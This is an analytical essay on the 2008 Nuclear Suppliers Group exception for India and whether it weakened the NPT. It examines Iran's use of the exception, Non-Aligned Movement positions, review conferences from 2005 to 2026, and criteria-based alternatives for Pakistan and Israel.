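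In January 2006 David Mulford, the American ambassador in New Delhi, said publicly that Congress would probably stop considering the nuclear agreement if India did not vote against Iran. Many Indian politicians resented this. Prime Minister Singh had to defend India's vote in parliament, where he said it did not detract from India's "traditionally close and friendly relations" with Iran (Singh (2006), in *Statement regarding India's vote on the Iran Nuclear Issue*). The lower house debated it on 27 February.

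Larijani said that summer that Iran was not disappointed in terms of bilateral relations. He thought such votes would damage India's reputation before they harmed Iran. He also denied that they had complicated the gas contract, saying that Iran did not look at international issues "like a child".

American pressure probably influenced India, but it can't be the whole explanation. India did not want another nuclear-armed state in its region, and it was presenting itself as a responsible power. It voted against Iran again in November 2009, when the board voted 25 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to criticise Iran for building a hidden enrichment plant near Qom. By then India had its exception and the US Congress had approved the American agreement. In June 2022 India abstained on another resolution critical of Iran.

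The resolutions would all have passed without India's vote, but its support still helped Washington. Most non-aligned members of the board had abstained in 2005, and India's vote made it harder for Iran to present the dispute as a Western campaign against developing countries. India's support came from what it hoped to gain from the United States, so this was not a precedent effect. No other country changed its policy because of India's terms.

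### The Security Council votes

If Iran's argument had persuaded governments, some sign of it should appear in the Security Council's votes on six resolutions about Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. China and Russia could each have vetoed any of them.

| Date | Resolution | Main content | For, against, abstaining | Who did not vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2006 | 1696 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment | 14–1–0 | Qatar voted against |
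| 23 December 2006 | 1737 | First sanctions, on nuclear and missile trade | 15–0–0 | None |
| 24 March 2007 | 1747 | Ban on Iranian arms exports, more asset freezes | 15–0–0 | None |
| 3 March 2008 | 1803 | Travel bans and wider trade restrictions | 14–0–1 | Indonesia abstained |
| 27 September 2008 | 1835 | Repeated earlier demands, no new sanctions | 15–0–0 | None |
| 9 June 2010 | 1929 | Ban on heavy weapons sales to Iran, wider financial restrictions | 12–2–1 | Brazil and Turkey voted against, Lebanon abstained |

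China and Russia voted in favour all six times. Both wanted to protect their business in Iran and bargained for milder sanctions, but this gave Iran only limited relief. Larijani claimed not to be surprised when they backed the first resolution. "We are standing on our own two feet," he said, according to an interview report reproduced by MEMRI (2006).

The Council voted on its Iran resolution on 27 September 2008, three weeks after the NSG had exempted India. Any anger over the exception should have been fresh, yet every member voted for the resolution. It imposed no new penalties, though, so it was easy to support.

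Iran did better in June 2010, a month after it had pressed its case at the review conference, when Brazil and Turkey voted against new sanctions. But the two countries had a more direct reason for their votes than Iran's argument about India. On 17 May they had persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and they thought new sanctions would end this diplomatic opening. Both also belonged to the NSG and had joined the 2008 consensus on India, so they were badly placed to call it unjust.

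Governments could share Iran's complaint about the rules without excusing its conduct. At the 2010 committee meeting where Soltanieh spoke, South Africa, a leading non-aligned country, asked Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA and to apply an Additional Protocol. Iran's argument may still have made some governments less eager to enforce the sanctions, an effect that votes would not show. But Iran needed a permanent member of the Security Council to block the sanctions, and it never persuaded one to do so.

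### How India dropped out of the argument

Iran had been comparing itself with Israel all along. When the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, Zarif began his speech with the Israeli prime minister's recent remarks about Israel's nuclear weapons (Zarif (2006)). Iran also objected to NATO's nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to deliver them. Iran says this breaches the treaty's ban on transferring weapons. NATO says the United States keeps control of the bombs and the arrangement predates the treaty.

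Iran kept making these two complaints after it stopped raising the one about India. In a 2015 speech to the review conference's committee on non-proliferation, Iran's ambassador in Vienna criticised nuclear sharing and spent several pages on Israel, but did not mention India or the NSG's decision (Najafi 2015). Iran's demand had also narrowed, from ending nuclear cooperation with all non-members in 2010 to banning nuclear transfers to Israel alone.

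AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021, became a new example before the next conference. Under it, the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines that carry conventional weapons. Critics worry because the submarines' reactors use weapon-grade uranium, and safeguards agreements let a non-nuclear-weapon state withdraw material from normal inspection to use it for naval propulsion.

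At the 2022 conference, Iran's representative went straight from AUKUS to demanding that governments abandon double standards (Eshragh Jahromi's *Statement on "Nuclear Non-Proliferation"* (2022)). He again asked for a ban on nuclear cooperation that would apply only to Israel, as Iran did at a preparatory meeting in 2024. At the UN in October 2025, Iran's complaints were about Israel, NATO, AUKUS, the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites that June, and the European attempt to restore UN sanctions (Rahimi Majd (2025)). Its main speech at the 2026 conference, Najafi (2026), made similar complaints.

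| Review conference | India exception | Israel | NATO nuclear sharing | AUKUS | Trade ban that Iran asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes, without naming India | Yes | Yes | Not yet announced | All countries outside the treaty |
| 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet announced | Israel |
| 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Israel |
| 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in the main speech |

Iran may have brought up India elsewhere after 2010, and it endorsed the Non-Aligned Movement's joint statements at all these later conferences, but it no longer emphasised the exception. Nobody in the NSG was proposing to reverse the decision, and Iran wanted good relations with India, which bought its oil. By May 2015 Iran was also close to a settlement that would lift sanctions and let it continue some enrichment, so it had less need to complain about India's terms.

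AUKUS also suited Iran's purposes better than the India exception did. Australia, like Iran, is a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so Iran can directly compare how Western governments treat two members. With India, Iran always had to explain why a non-member's terms should matter to its own case.

### The vice-presidency in April 2026

The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and elected Iran as one of its 34 vice-presidents. The conference chair, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said "the group of non-aligned and other states" had chosen Iran. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, called the choice "beyond shameful" and said Iran had shown contempt for its commitments under the treaty.

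Australia and the United Arab Emirates supported the American objection, and Britain, France and Germany expressed concern, according to *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program* (2026), an Associated Press report on WSB-TV's site. Russia objected to singling out Iran. Reza Najafi, the Iranian ambassador, called the American accusations baseless and said Iran, in turn, opposed an American vice-president.

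The dispute is evidence of some sympathy for Iran, but less than the American reaction implied. A vice-president of the conference has little power, and the groups normally settle their own nominations, so a country can get a post without the other members approving of its conduct. The non-aligned states were not unanimous either, since the United Arab Emirates belongs to the movement. Even so, the group evidently did not regard Iran as an outcast, because it nominated Iran while Iran was refusing inspectors access to the sites that the United States had bombed in June 2025.

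The war explains this better than the India exception does. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran twice in less than a year, citing its nuclear programme both times. In his speech two days after the election, Najafi said that the United States, "along with a nuclear armed non-party", had struck the safeguarded facilities of a treaty member. This was a much stronger form of the complaint Larijani and Zarif had made in 2006, with Israel in place of India.

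The exception may have contributed to a general belief that the rules are looser for America's friends, but Iran did not cite the exception in that speech. Iran could already make the same comparison by pointing to Israel before 2008, and could have continued to do so if the NSG had never voted on India.

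## Did non-aligned states' commitment to the treaty weaken?

No country has left the NPT since the Nuclear Suppliers Group approved the India exception, and many more countries accept strict inspections now than did in 2008. Non-aligned governments complained about the exception, and at the 2010 review conference some used it as an argument against taking on new duties. But most of them had opposed those duties before the exception, so it is hard to tell how much it added to their opposition.

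The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) has about 120 members, most of them developing countries. In 2010, 116 of them belonged to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, making up about three-fifths of its membership. They speak as a bloc at the review conferences that treaty members normally hold every five years. If the exception widely weakened commitment to the treaty, the group's statements or its members' actions should show it.

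### What the movement demanded on nuclear trade

In April 2007 the American plan for India was nearly two years old, but the NSG had not yet voted on it. That month the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties set out its views on inspections in *Safeguards* (2007), which contains no demand about nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty. The group may have raised the subject in another paper that year.

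Three years later, nuclear supply to states outside the treaty took up four paragraphs of the non-aligned states' main working paper. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties (2010) recalled the 1995 promise that new supply should require full-scope safeguards, and asked treaty members to ban any transfer to outside states that was inconsistent with that promise. It also asked members not to give any outside state a status contrary to the treaty. The exception for India is the obvious reason for this new emphasis.

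The demand then became stricter. The 2010 wording left room to argue about which transfers were inconsistent with the 1995 promise, but the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2013) applied the ban to all countries outside the treaty "without exception". According to the text in The Iran Primer's *Zarif Addresses UN Arms Conference* (2015), the group's position at the 2015 conference was that a country had to adhere to the treaty and to full-scope safeguards before receiving any nuclear cooperation. The group said members "shall refrain" from transfers to countries that did not meet these conditions, whereas the 1995 decision had said only "should".

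The position has hardly changed since then. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties repeated it in 2018 and 2019, in papers for the conference that eventually met in 2022, and again in its 2025 *Safeguards* paper. On 4 May 2026, Indonesia read out the same two sentences for the group in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026).

The wording hardened until 2015 and then stayed the same. The repetition is weak evidence that members feel strongly, because a bloc of more than a hundred governments finds it easier to keep an agreed sentence than to reopen it. In Indonesia's statement, the demand was the last substantive point, and the Middle East got much more space. But the group has not dropped its objection, and it has never accepted the exception as normal.

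The group also wanted exporters to lift their restrictions on sales to treaty members that had accepted full-scope safeguards. It objected to the difference in treatment between members and outsiders, because it thought members were getting less than the 1995 promises called for and one outsider was getting more.

### Why the movement did not name India

None of these documents names India, although the 2010 paper has separate paragraphs demanding a ban on nuclear trade with Israel. Even Iran's foreign minister, speaking for the group in 2015, did not name India, though he condemned Israel at length.

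India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement and still belongs to it. Only the movement's treaty members write its papers for review conferences, but they also meet India at the movement's summits, where decisions need consensus, and many have close ties with India. A general rule about "States not parties to the Treaty" let the group object to the terms India received without quarrelling with it. Israel, by contrast, is not a member, and the Arab states in the movement have strong reasons to single it out.

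Some non-aligned governments had also helped approve the exception. South Africa, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Brazil, an observer, both belonged to the NSG in 2008, and either could have blocked the decision. Potter, Lewis and colleagues (2010) note in *The 2010 NPT Review Conference* that several key members and observers of the movement had endorsed the decision. Uzbekistan, another member, has since sold India uranium.

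Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which are outside the movement, also consented, although they had been among the exception's most persistent critics inside the NSG. They had wanted trade to end automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon, and a ban on sales of enrichment technology, but the decision included neither. The United States lobbied hard, and India restated its testing moratorium the day before the decision. A small government that held out alone would have been blamed in Washington and New Delhi for a failure that most of the large suppliers wanted to avoid.

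A government can give way under pressure and remain resentful, so their consent does not prove they were satisfied. But it did weaken their position afterwards, because any NSG member that criticised the exception at a treaty meeting was criticising a decision it had allowed.

### The argument over "existing" supply in 2010

The exception caused the most trouble at the May 2010 review conference, where many states pointed out that it contradicted the 1995 promise. That promise covered only "new supply arrangements", so the non-aligned group, with Arab members pressing hardest, tried to extend it to existing ones. Potter and colleagues thought the aim was to prevent similar deals with Israel or Pakistan, though the change would also have covered existing agreements with India.

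Most NSG members did not want to defend their decision openly, and the United States did not defend it on principle. Its representative said that Washington was ready to reaffirm the 1995 promise as a political rather than a legal obligation, but would not revisit the Indian deal whatever the conference decided. France supported this position. Potter and colleagues report that many delegates concluded that states could choose which conference decisions to keep.

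This did damage because conference decisions are how members add to the treaty without amending it. If the United States could treat one decision as optional, other governments had less reason to feel bound by the rest. The exception was only one cause. At the failed 2005 conference, before the Indian plan existed, the United States had played down the disarmament steps that members agreed to in 2000.

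### What all parties agreed

The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) records the outcome in two parts. The first, a review of the previous five years, repeats the 1995 supply condition almost word for word. But members had not agreed on this review, so a footnote calls it "the responsibility of the President", Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines. They did agree on the second part, a plan of 64 actions.

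The agreed part also includes the supply condition, though only by reference. In it, all parties reaffirm the 1995 decision and single out paragraphs 9 to 13, which include the supply condition in paragraph 12. Action 35 also urges members to keep their nuclear exports in "full conformity" with the 1995 decision. So every party reaffirmed the condition, including the United States, which had just announced that reaffirming it would change nothing about India.

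The same conference softened two passages, and India's new position may have played a part in both. One concerned countries outside the treaty. The draft called on India and Pakistan by name to join, but the United States insisted on removing that paragraph. The reference to Israel stayed, so Israel was the only outsider named, which angered its government. The agreed text still asks all countries outside the treaty to join promptly and without conditions.

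The other passage concerned the Additional Protocol, which Western governments wanted to make a condition of nuclear supply. A draft encouraged exporters to consider, before approving a sale, whether the buyer had a protocol in force. Many non-aligned members opposed this, and some cited the India exception as proof that the NSG applied double standards. Action 37 of the final text mentions "IAEA safeguards obligations" but not the protocol.

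Governments cited the exception while resisting a specific measure, and the final version of that measure was weaker. This is the best evidence that the exception harmed the treaty. But these governments had other objections, which they probably would have raised anyway. Many saw the NSG as a cartel and thought that new conditions infringed their right to peaceful nuclear energy. In 2007 the non-aligned states had already written that voluntary steps must not turn into legal obligations. Some also feared that treaty members without an additional protocol would be counted as violators. One delegation said that it had come to the conference in compliance with the treaty and "would not leave in noncompliance".

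### Membership and inspections since 2008

*Evaluating the 2010 NPT Review Conference* (Dhanapala, 2010) lists 190 members of the treaty in 2010. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) lists 191, because Palestine joined in 2015. North Korea, the only country ever to announce its withdrawal, did so before the American plan for India.

The Additional Protocol is a better measure of commitment than treaty membership, because signing it is voluntary and a government can refuse with few consequences. A country that leaves the treaty loses its claim to nuclear trade and makes its neighbours suspect a weapons programme, so a government could be very angry about India and still not want to leave.

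The number of states with additional protocols has kept growing. The IAEA counted a little over 80 with one in force at the end of 2007, the 2010 conference recorded 102 states applying one, and the figure is now about 140. Non-aligned countries account for much of the increase. Growth has slowed since 2010, but that would have happened anyway as fewer willing countries were left to join.

In a 2007 paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties welcomed by name twelve states that had recently signed the Additional Protocol. These states had not yet brought it into force when India received its exception in 2008, so any that were disillusioned could have stopped. Most brought it into force, including Vietnam in 2012 and Thailand and Senegal in 2017. Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia had not done so by the end of 2024. Belarus belongs to the NSG and agreed to the exception, so resentment can hardly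 be its reason. Resentment may have held back Malaysia and Tunisia, but a slow legislature could also explain the delay.

Brazil, one of the governments that refused to sign, gave its reason in its defence strategy of December 2008, a few months after the exception. The strategy ruled out any extension of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. Egypt had long refused because of Israel's arsenal. Both positions would make sense even if the NSG had never voted on India.

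The Non-Aligned Movement's papers became less supportive of the Additional Protocol even as more member states accepted it. The 2007 paper welcomed ratifications and mentioned the protocol among the agreements under which the IAEA should work. The papers of 2013 and 2025 do neither, and in 2026 the movement called full-scope safeguards "the universal standard for verification", which treats the protocol as optional. India's terms may have contributed, but Iran is a likelier influence. It stopped applying its own protocol in 2006 and chaired the movement from 2012 to 2016.

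Regional agreements also grew stronger when the treaties that ban nuclear weapons in Africa and Central Asia came into force in 2009. The movement's 2010 paper welcomed both. The African treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. This made the condition that the NSG had just waived for India legally binding on them. Most of the ratifications came before 2008, so the treaties were not a response to the exception, but they do show that African governments had not given up on the safeguards rule.

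### The prohibition treaty of 2017

Some observers see the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a sign that its supporters lack confidence in the NPT. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the new treaty, and it came into force in January 2021. It bans nuclear weapons for every country that joins, without a separate class of nuclear-weapon states. More than seventy countries had joined by the end of 2025, many of them non-aligned, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

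The exception for India probably had little to do with the push for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Support was already strong in May 2010, when Potter and colleagues observed unusually broad backing for a convention against nuclear weapons and for disarmament deadlines. Non-nuclear states attributed this to the slow pace of disarmament. Later conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, including one in Vienna in 2014, gave the campaign its main argument. A government whose chief grievance was the exception would have gained nothing by joining the ban treaty, which does not bind India or stop anyone from selling it reactors for peaceful use.

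Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which criticized the exception in 2008, are all members of the prohibition treaty. They had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades before the exception, so joining fits their earlier policy. Members of the new treaty keep their NPT obligations and promise to keep their existing safeguards, so joining does not amount to abandoning the NPT.

### The failed review conferences

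The last three review conferences ended without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) explains why each failed. The table also includes the two earlier conferences, which Potter and colleagues cover.

| Conference | Agreed document | Main recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | No | Procedural disputes took up more than half of the time |
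| 2010 | Yes, an action plan | The United States and Egypt compromised on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | The United States blocked a proposal for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran rejected it |

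The trade exception for India is not the recorded reason for any failure to reach agreement. The United States, Russia and Iran prevented agreement, and of the three only Iran is non-aligned.

The order of events is also evidence against the exception as a cause. The 2005 conference failed in May, two months before Washington announced its plan for India. The 2010 conference succeeded, though it met twenty months after the NSG's vote, when anger over the exception was fresh and delegates argued about it at length. Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who had presided over the 1995 conference, had listed the exception among the reasons to expect failure, partly because some feared that Israel would receive one next. Egypt persuaded the other non-aligned states to accept less on disarmament than they wanted, in return for a promised conference on the Middle East.

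The success of the 2010 review conference may hide some damage, though. President Obama had revived hopes of disarmament in a speech in Prague the year before, and had just signed a new arms treaty with Russia. His policy gained the United States goodwill while the exception was losing it some. Anger over the exception might have been clearer under another president, and Obama might have won stronger language on inspections if the exception had not been made.

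At the 2026 conference, the drafts shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The last version still included a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the document forward. He then proposed a smaller agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

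The document might have failed over other disputes if it had not failed over Iran. European governments, Japan and South Korea were unhappy that Viet had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia. Six countries that campaign for disarmament (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Their complaint in 2026 was about disarmament, and four of the six had allowed the exception for India as NSG members in 2008.

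### Can resentment do harm if nobody leaves?

Ashley Tellis, an American scholar who had worked on the Indian agreement as an official, concluded that the nonproliferation regime had survived it (Tellis (2023)). That is true, but survival is a low standard, because members can stay in the treaty and still refuse new inspections, withhold support when another member cheats, or send junior diplomats to meetings that need ministers. After the latest failure, Daryl Kimball similarly found that rhetorical support for the treaty remained strong but follow-through was weak (Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*).

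Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that for much of the developing world the issues are "overwhelmingly about the justice and fairness" of the regime's norms, rules and procedures. In *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment called India's exemption "selective non-enforcement" and noted that many states understand fairness as enforcing the rules on everyone. The United States was exempting a partner while asking other governments to be stricter with Iran. Essays like these explain the grievance and show that it is widely held, but they don't measure how much it reduces cooperation.

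Jeffrey Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* is the most systematic attempt to connect states' grievances to their behaviour. Knopf asked whether disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states makes other countries more willing to support nonproliferation. He sorted the arguments on both sides into five groups (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology), worked out how each was supposed to work, and identified the tests that would bear on it. On balance he expected signs of commitment to disarmament to increase support for nonproliferation, but he warned that so many other things influence governments that disarmament alone would not solve the regime's problems.

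His question was about disarmament, but much of the reasoning applies to the exception for India. If governments cooperate more when powerful states honour the bargain, they should cooperate somewhat less when those states waive part of it for a friendly country. If disarmament has only a modest effect on cooperation, one exception for reactor sales probably has a smaller one.

Critics doubt that there is any effect. In a debate summarised by the Belfer Center, they point out that the United States and Russia made deep cuts in their arsenals without a noticeable increase in other countries' support. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, published while Obama was in office, accepted that his policy might have improved the atmosphere at treaty meetings, but found no change in governments' actions or even their stated positions. It cited the non-aligned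 summit in Tehran, which had just endorsed Iran's interpretation of the treaty. If goodwill has so little effect on governments, resentment may not have much either. The political scientist Liviu Horovitz thinks predictions of the treaty's collapse are exaggerated, because most members still benefit from it.

These critics are persuasive about large decisions, such as whether to leave the treaty or build a bomb, where security matters far more than fairness. They are less persuasive about small voluntary steps, such as accepting an inspection measure. A government loses very little by refusing one, so a sense of unfairness could be enough to decide the matter. The 2010 debate also provides some evidence of harm in this area.

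*Norm Contestation and Power Dynamics in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Bano, 2025) treats the deal as a case of norm contestation, in which governments dispute what a shared rule requires. This approach fits the 2010 conference well, where both sides claimed to uphold the 1995 promise but disagreed on what it meant. It also suggests that counting members is the wrong way to look for damage to the treaty, because a rule can keep all its supporters and still lose force if they no longer agree on when it applies.

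Better evidence would have to come from individual governments. The clearest case would be a government that was close to accepting an Additional Protocol before 2008, then drew back and gave the exception for India as its reason in private as well as in public. Private reasons matter because a government that has already decided to refuse will cite any available unfairness. Researchers could also compare the exception's loudest critics with similar countries that kept quiet, and check whether the critics became slower to accept new inspections after 2008. This test would need the critics' earlier records, because many of them were already reluctant.

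Votes on other members' violations could also show whether commitment weakened. Half as many IAEA board members abstained on Iran in 2009 as in 2005, whereas a general loss of cooperation would have increased abstentions. The comparison is rough because the board's membership changes every year and the evidence against Iran had grown.

The records of Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, which in 2010 led the resistance to making the Additional Protocol a requirement, would be the most useful. South Africa had brought its own protocol into force in 2002, so it was not objecting to the inspections themselves. Brazil and South Africa had both agreed to the exception for India. Their diplomatic files might show whether officials regretted agreeing by 2010, or whether India was a convenient example in an argument about disarmament that they were already making.

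## Would published criteria have done less harm than an exception for one state?

The suppliers could have opened trade with India by publishing conditions and selling reactors to any state outside the NPT that met them, which diplomats call a criteria-based approach. This would have removed some of Pakistan's grievance. It would probably not have stopped China's reactor sales, and it might have angered the NPT's members more than the exception did.

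### Why the suppliers named India

According to Hibbs, Washington at first considered specific criteria that India would have to meet. It then joined France and Russia, which also wanted to sell India nuclear equipment, in insisting on a unique exception without conditions. The criteria would have covered only India, but suppliers would have found it hard to limit a written standard to one country. Hibbs suggests suppliers may have feared that Israel and Pakistan would show they met the standard and demand the same exemption.

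Conditions also carried a commercial risk. Foreign reactor companies had to spend heavily to prepare for Indian projects, and the trade could have stopped if India later failed to meet a condition.

The September 2008 decision lists seven steps that India had taken, somewhat like a set of criteria, but it offers nothing to another country that takes the same steps. Hibbs reports that participants in the 2011 Brussels workshop still disagreed about what the decision meant. Some called it a singular exception, while others saw it as a shift towards including every nuclear supplier, whether or not it had joined the treaty.

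Governments in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar informal group that restricts missile exports, had also preferred to keep their discretion. Early members agreed that transparent criteria for admitting new members would not be practical. The group later let in Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without making them give up their offensive missile programmes.

### Israel's proposal of 2007

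In March 2007, while the United States was seeking an exception for India alone, Israel gave the NSG a dozen proposed criteria for deciding which countries outside the NPT could have nuclear trade.

The documents became public that September, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007) compared them with India's record. One criterion required an outsider to comply fully with every nuclear cooperation agreement it had made. India would have struggled to meet this because of its 1974 test, which it still calls peaceful. India's relations with Iran raised doubts about whether it met other criteria.

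The Association also noticed that the Israeli list did not require an outsider to join the test ban treaty or to stop making bomb material. Israel would have found these conditions the hardest to meet. It had signed the test ban but not ratified it, and it could hardly promise to stop producing material for weapons it has never confirmed having.

Israel did have some interest in nuclear power, and had kept a reactor site available in the Negev desert since choosing it in the 1970s. An unnamed Israeli quoted in Horner's *Israel States Strong Interest in Nuclear Energy* called the American choice of an India-only exception "myopic". He wanted suppliers to adopt the principle "the harder you try, the more you qualify for", and thought Israel would be willing to import reactor fuel and send the used fuel abroad. But Bush administration officials had explicitly ruled out similar arrangements for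 Israel and Pakistan.

The commentary *Why India and Not Israel?* (Watching America, 2008), published eleven days after the NSG's vote, argued that the suppliers had no principled reason to exempt India but not Israel. It pointed out that Israel had signed the test ban and had never publicly denigrated the NPT.

### The proposals of 2011

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, China began reviewing its plans for nuclear power. Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich (2011), in *A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*, saw a chance to bring China's nuclear sales to Pakistan back under the NSG's rules. They wanted the group to agree on conditions for trade with any state that lacked full-scope safeguards, with Pakistan as the first test.

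China needed an incentive to agree, since it was already building the reactors without asking permission. The proposal was to offer it licences for foreign reactor technology. China wanted to become a major exporter, and the hope was that it would value that long-term business more than two sales to Pakistan.

Dalton explained the conditions to a group of Chinese experts, according to a Carnegie Endowment summary of the discussion. Pakistan would have to match what India promised in 2008, including an Additional Protocol, a testing moratorium and restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. He added conditions on nuclear safety, protection against theft and terrorism, and restraint in producing bomb material. He also wanted Pakistan to do more against groups that carry out attacks abroad.

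One of the Chinese experts replied that the United States should lead by example and suggested building up the criteria in layers to make compliance easier. Another thought China's safety record made an accident unlikely. Dalton acknowledged that Pakistan would find it difficult to accept a fissile material cutoff treaty.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote a stricter list for a different purpose in *NSG Membership* (2011). It set fourteen conditions for any non-NPT state that wanted to join the group. A candidate would have to accept the main obligations of the five nuclear-weapon states, including the duty to negotiate on disarmament, and ratify the test ban, though its ratification would take effect only once the United States and China had ratified too. Goldschmidt admitted that some existing members might not meet all of his conditions, but thought it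 fair to ask more of countries that refused full-scope safeguards.

Pakistan endorsed general criteria in principle but did not publish a comparable list. Zamir Akram, its former ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, called for equitable criteria covering nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel (Akram 2016, in *The NSG after Seoul*). He warned that Pakistan should make sure India's friends did not push through criteria written for India. He also said Pakistan's main aim was to block exclusive membership for India, which suggests he valued the criteria partly as a way to do that.

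### Who would have qualified

The table applies the main conditions from these lists to the three countries' records at the end of 2016. It also covers the formula that Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, drafted that year for the NSG's membership dispute.

| Condition | Who proposed it | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian plants declared and under safeguards | Carnegie Endowment, Grossi | Yes, with eight large power reactors left off the civilian list | Power reactors inspected, but no formal separation from military plants | One research reactor inspected, Dimona closed |
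| Additional Protocol in force | Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt, Grossi | Yes, a limited one | No | No |
| No nuclear tests | Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt, Grossi | Voluntary moratorium | Voluntary moratorium | No declared test |
| Test ban treaty ratified | Goldschmidt | Not signed | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Export controls in line with the NSG's guidelines | Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt | Yes | Yes on paper, after the Khan network | Yes |
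| Earlier nuclear agreements honoured | Israel | Disputed because of the 1974 test | Unclear | Unclear |
| Restraint on bomb material or support for a ban | Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt | Supports talks, still producing | Still producing, blocks talks | Not declared |
| Nuclear terrorism convention ratified | Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt | Yes | No | Signed only |

None of the three would have met every condition. India would have done best, partly because several conditions repeat promises it had already made. Pakistan could have fixed some of its failures within a year or two by signing agreements. But it could not undo Khan's sales, and it did not want to limit its production of bomb material.

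The wording of a condition can also decide who passes. If a rule requires every power reactor to be open to inspectors, Pakistan qualifies and India does not. Indian analysts have preferred to count what each country newly opens to inspection. *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Balachandran, Kazi and Patil, 2016) points out that India volunteered eight reactors it had no obligation to open. Pakistan had none to volunteer, because its power reactors were imported under safeguards. Both measures are reasonable, and either could be used in a published rule that named no country.

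### The membership dispute of 2016

The NSG tried to agree on membership criteria when India and Pakistan applied to join. Membership is separate from permission to buy reactors, but the dispute shows how members behave when they have to write a general rule for outsiders.

The group already had a list of factors for judging candidates, including NPT membership or an equivalent agreement. *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy for States Not Party to the NPT* (Hibbs, 2016) explains that the group weighs these factors but does not require candidates to meet them, as it would with criteria. A 2011 American discussion paper stressed that the factors were not mandatory. According to Biswas, it also said that admitting one country would set no precedent for others.

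India applied to join the NSG in May 2016. About a week later, on 18 May, Pakistan promised the IAEA that it would follow the NSG's guidelines, and it applied the next day, according to Balachandran's *India and the NSG Membership*. The members met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June and admitted neither country.

China had changed its position by then. Before the 2008 vote it had urged the group to decide on the basis of "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean that Pakistan deserved equal consideration. By 2015 it said it would not support India while the United States kept China out of the missile group. Its foreign ministry eventually said that India would first have to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. At Seoul, China and several other states insisted that treaty membership be a key criterion.

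This was a general rule, and other members had principled reasons to support it. But it also shut out Pakistan, so many governments doubted that China was serious about admitting its ally. Some members and senior Indian diplomats thought China was acting on its rivalry with India. Hibbs had written in February 2016 that no member had ever blocked a candidate for reasons of national interest, but if this view was right, China did so four months later.

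Grossi, who had just chaired the NSG and later became head of the IAEA, led the search for a compromise. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* reproduces his draft of 6 December 2016. Applicants would separate their civilian plants from military ones, place the civilian plants under safeguards with an Additional Protocol, and promise not to use imports in uninspected plants. They would commit not to test nuclear weapons, explain their policy on the test ban treaty and support disarmament. Each would also agree not to block any later applicant from outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that all the other members supported.

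This last commitment addressed the fear that India would enter first and then keep Pakistan out. Hibbs reports that Grossi had obtained India's agreement in principle. But India would only have promised not to be the sole member blocking Pakistan. Any other member could still have kept Pakistan out, without India having to block it.

The Arms Control Association objected that India would need to do nothing beyond its 2008 promises. Pakistan would have had to make new commitments, and even as a member it would have needed a separate exemption to buy reactors, because the 1992 rule applies to the buyer's safeguards. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the reported terms "clearly discriminatory" but repeated its support for a criteria-based approach, according to Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017).

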